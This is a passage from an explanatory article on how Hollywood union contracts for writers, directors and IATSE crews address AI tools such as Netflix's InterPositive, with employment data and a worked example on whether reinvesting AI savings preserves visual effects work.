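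The writers' rule has a similar gap. Studios must tell the Writers Guild of America (WGA) if they license members' work to train a commercial AI system, according to the WGA (2026). The Miami Herald reports that directors also get notice when a studio licenses their work for training. TheWrap reported that during the 2026 talks, the studios refused to share revenue from public AI models, arguing that licensing to AI companies wasn't yet a real source of income. Even if they had agreed, tools that Netflix keeps for its own productions would have produced no such revenue to share.

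Writers otherwise have little to fear from these tools, which don't write scripts. Their contract keeps the 2023 protections and runs until May 2030. They approved it with 90.38% in favour (WGA, 2026), although they too had been losing work. The union attributes those losses to a shrinking industry.

Directors gained a right that clearly applies to InterPositive's tools. The Directors Guild of America says its new contract, which members ratified in June, gives directors control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). Studios negotiating to hire a director must also disclose whether and how they plan to use AI.

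The right to control AI footage could make it harder for a studio to generate a regretful look on the rooftop performer's face after the director has left. But most directors still lack final cut, so a dispute could depend on where control of the footage ends and the studio's right to edit the film begins. The contract also requires that a person keep doing the work of the guild's members, who include assistant directors. That requirement doesn't cover effects artists, who aren't members.

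### The crew can bargain but can't block AI

Editors, colourists, camera operators and lighting technicians mostly work under contracts negotiated by the crew union, IATSE. Its main agreement with the studio alliance, which includes Netflix, runs from 2024 to 31 July 2027, so the union didn't renegotiate it in 2026.

One contract clause bars employers from requiring anyone to write AI prompts that would displace a covered colleague, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. In Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE’s AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), labour lawyer Ivy Kagan Bierman praised the union for considering displacement by fellow workers as well as by producers.

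The clause may matter less for InterPositive, because training a model on dailies and marking a wire for removal may not count as writing prompts. Netflix could also ask its own InterPositive staff to run the software. *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool* reports that employers can't outsource AI work to non-union labour, but it isn't clear whether that would cover Netflix's own staff.

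IATSE's *2024 2027 IA Basic Agreement* gives the union several ways to influence the use of AI:

- Each studio must meet the union every quarter if asked, and identify important AI tools that could affect its members. The union can send up to eight representatives, who must sign confidentiality agreements.
- The studio must bargain over the effects on workers if the union asks, as the law requires.
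- The two sides will set up training, which they call the preferred way to deal with the effects of new technology.

The union can take a broken promise to an arbitrator, who can award compensation but can't prohibit or restrict any AI system. If Netflix replaced half the clean-up work on a series with AI, the union could seek money or retraining for its members, but an arbitrator couldn't order Netflix to stop using the software.

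Another weakness is that a studio can temporarily test an AI system on a working production without triggering the contract's rules on technological change. This exemption could easily apply to InterPositive's software, which was unfinished when Netflix bought it. The contract sets no number of weeks or films after which a test becomes normal use, so the union and Netflix could disagree about when the stronger rules begin.

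### How many effects workers have a union contract?

Only a small minority of US visual effects workers appear to have a union contract, though no reliable count seems to exist. The recent organising drive began in 2023 with just over 50 workers at Marvel and 18 at Disney. In early 2024, 88 people who worked on the *Avatar* films were eligible to vote on joining a union. Together, these groups total about 160 people, compared with tens of thousands of effects artists and animators in the United States.

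Visual effects workers have continued to unionize since. *'Star Wars' On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE* (Ray, 2026) reported in July that workers on several *Star Wars* productions had joined the union to bargain together. Joining lets workers negotiate, but they don't have a contract until they reach a deal. Effects workers at Apple Studios got a contract in the autumn that covers minimum pay, overtime and AI, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract* (2026).

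Even with these newer groups, the drive has probably reached only hundreds of people. It has also focused on studios' direct employees. Outside companies do most of the painting and compositing, often in India, Canada or Britain, and a contract at Apple doesn't cover their artists.

### What the employment figures show

The clearest losses are in Los Angeles. Motion picture jobs in Los Angeles County fell 30%, from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later, according to US government payroll figures. These figures cover everyone from accountants to camera crews, so they don't show what happened to effects artists.

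FilmLA, which issues most of the area's filming permits, provides more recent evidence. It counts shoot days, each of which is one crew's permission to film on location during a 24-hour period. The count excludes most work on studio stages.

| Year | Shoot days in Los Angeles | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,792 | −2% |
| 2023 | 24,873 | −32% |
| 2024 | 23,480 | −6% |
| 2025 | 19,694 | −16% |

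AI can't explain most of this decline. About 70% of it came in 2023, when the strikes stopped production and AI video models could make only short, crude clips. The later fall is harder to interpret, because better models arrived while studios were also making fewer shows and filming more of them elsewhere.

The number of shows had started to fall before AI video tools were good enough for most productions. The television network FX counted 599 scripted series for US audiences in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Streaming companies had begun to care more about profit after years of spending heavily to win subscribers. Fewer series mean less work for effects artists even if every shot takes as long as before.

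Work has also moved abroad, partly because of tax incentives. In 2025 Britain introduced a higher tax credit for visual effects, worth 39% of eligible costs before tax and about 29% after it. A studio could save about $290,000 on $1 million of eligible effects work without any new software. An artist in Los Angeles who loses a job this way might blame AI, and the extra work in London might make AI seem harmless to artists there.

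Mergers also lead to job losses. Paramount cut about 2,000 jobs after merging with Skydance in 2025, mostly by removing overlapping roles. Effects companies have had financial troubles too. Technicolor, which owned the large effects company MPC, collapsed in early 2025. Its management blamed the writers' strike, the cost of splitting up the old company and the slow recovery from the pandemic.

The most widely quoted estimate of AI's effect on jobs is a forecast by the consultancy CVL Economics, which surveyed 300 entertainment executives in late 2023. It projected that AI would disrupt about 118,500 US film, television and animation jobs by 2026, including jobs that companies would merge or change as well as those they would cut. The forecast period is now ending, but the total fall in employment can't be used to test the forecast, because strikes, cancelled series and work moving abroad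 also contributed to the fall.

A study from outside film shows how researchers could separate the causes. In August 2025, Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers in jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. After allowing for changes that affected a whole company, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the exposed jobs did not have the same decline.

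The study mostly reflects jobs such as programming and customer service, so its 13% figure shouldn't be applied to compositors. But the pattern is a reason to watch junior clean-up jobs. If AI were the main cause of job losses at an effects company, those jobs should shrink faster than jobs such as production management, whereas a shortage of films should reduce both.

IATSE is only now building up its own research. In October 2026, it appointed Jillian Arnold to a new post studying how technology affects its members' work (IATSE, 2026). On 4 December, it announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study AI's effects on entertainment workers (IATSE, 2026). Data on hours worked per finished effects shot, broken down by craft and experience, would be especially useful.

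### Would reinvestment preserve the work?

Netflix expects to spend much of what it saves with AI on more programmes. That could preserve jobs, but the same spending on effects wouldn't necessarily pay for as much work.

Suppose a conventional effects sequence costs $1 million, and 80% of that pays for 10,000 hours of labour at $80 an hour. If AI halved the cost to $500,000, Netflix would have to order two sequences to spend the same amount. Even then, artists would get fewer than 10,000 hours of work if computing, software and other costs took more than 20% of the new price.

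| Labour's share of the $500,000 cost | Hours per AI sequence | Hours from two sequences | Sequences needed for 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 60% | 3,750 | 7,500 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 3,125 | 6,250 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 4 |

If labour's share falls to 50%, artists lose 37.5% of their hours even if Netflix spends as much as before. To restore all 10,000 hours, Netflix would have to order 3.2 sequences and spend $1.6 million, 60% more than before. If hourly wages also rise because the remaining artists are more experienced, hours fall further.

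Netflix's total content budget is growing much more slowly than that. Gerut reports that the company spent $16.2 billion in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025. Even if it spends $20 billion in 2026, a rise of 17%, effects would need a larger share of the budget.

Some of the extra money will go to live programming, which creates little effects work. Netflix expects live programming to take just over 5% of its content spending in 2026, or about $1 billion. Money could also go to effects artists in another country, which would preserve work in the industry without helping the artists who lost it.

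Netflix could also keep some of the savings as profit. It forecasts that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, will rise from 29.5% in 2025 to 31.5% in 2026. But the Brazilian tax dispute lowered the 2025 figure, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the rise.

Reinvestment helps artists most when it pays for sequences that producers couldn't have afforded without AI. In the example where labour's share falls to 50%, each such sequence adds 3,125 hours of work. But replacing a conventional sequence with an AI one removes 6,875 hours, so Netflix would need to order 2.2 extra sequences for every one it replaced to keep artists' total hours the same.
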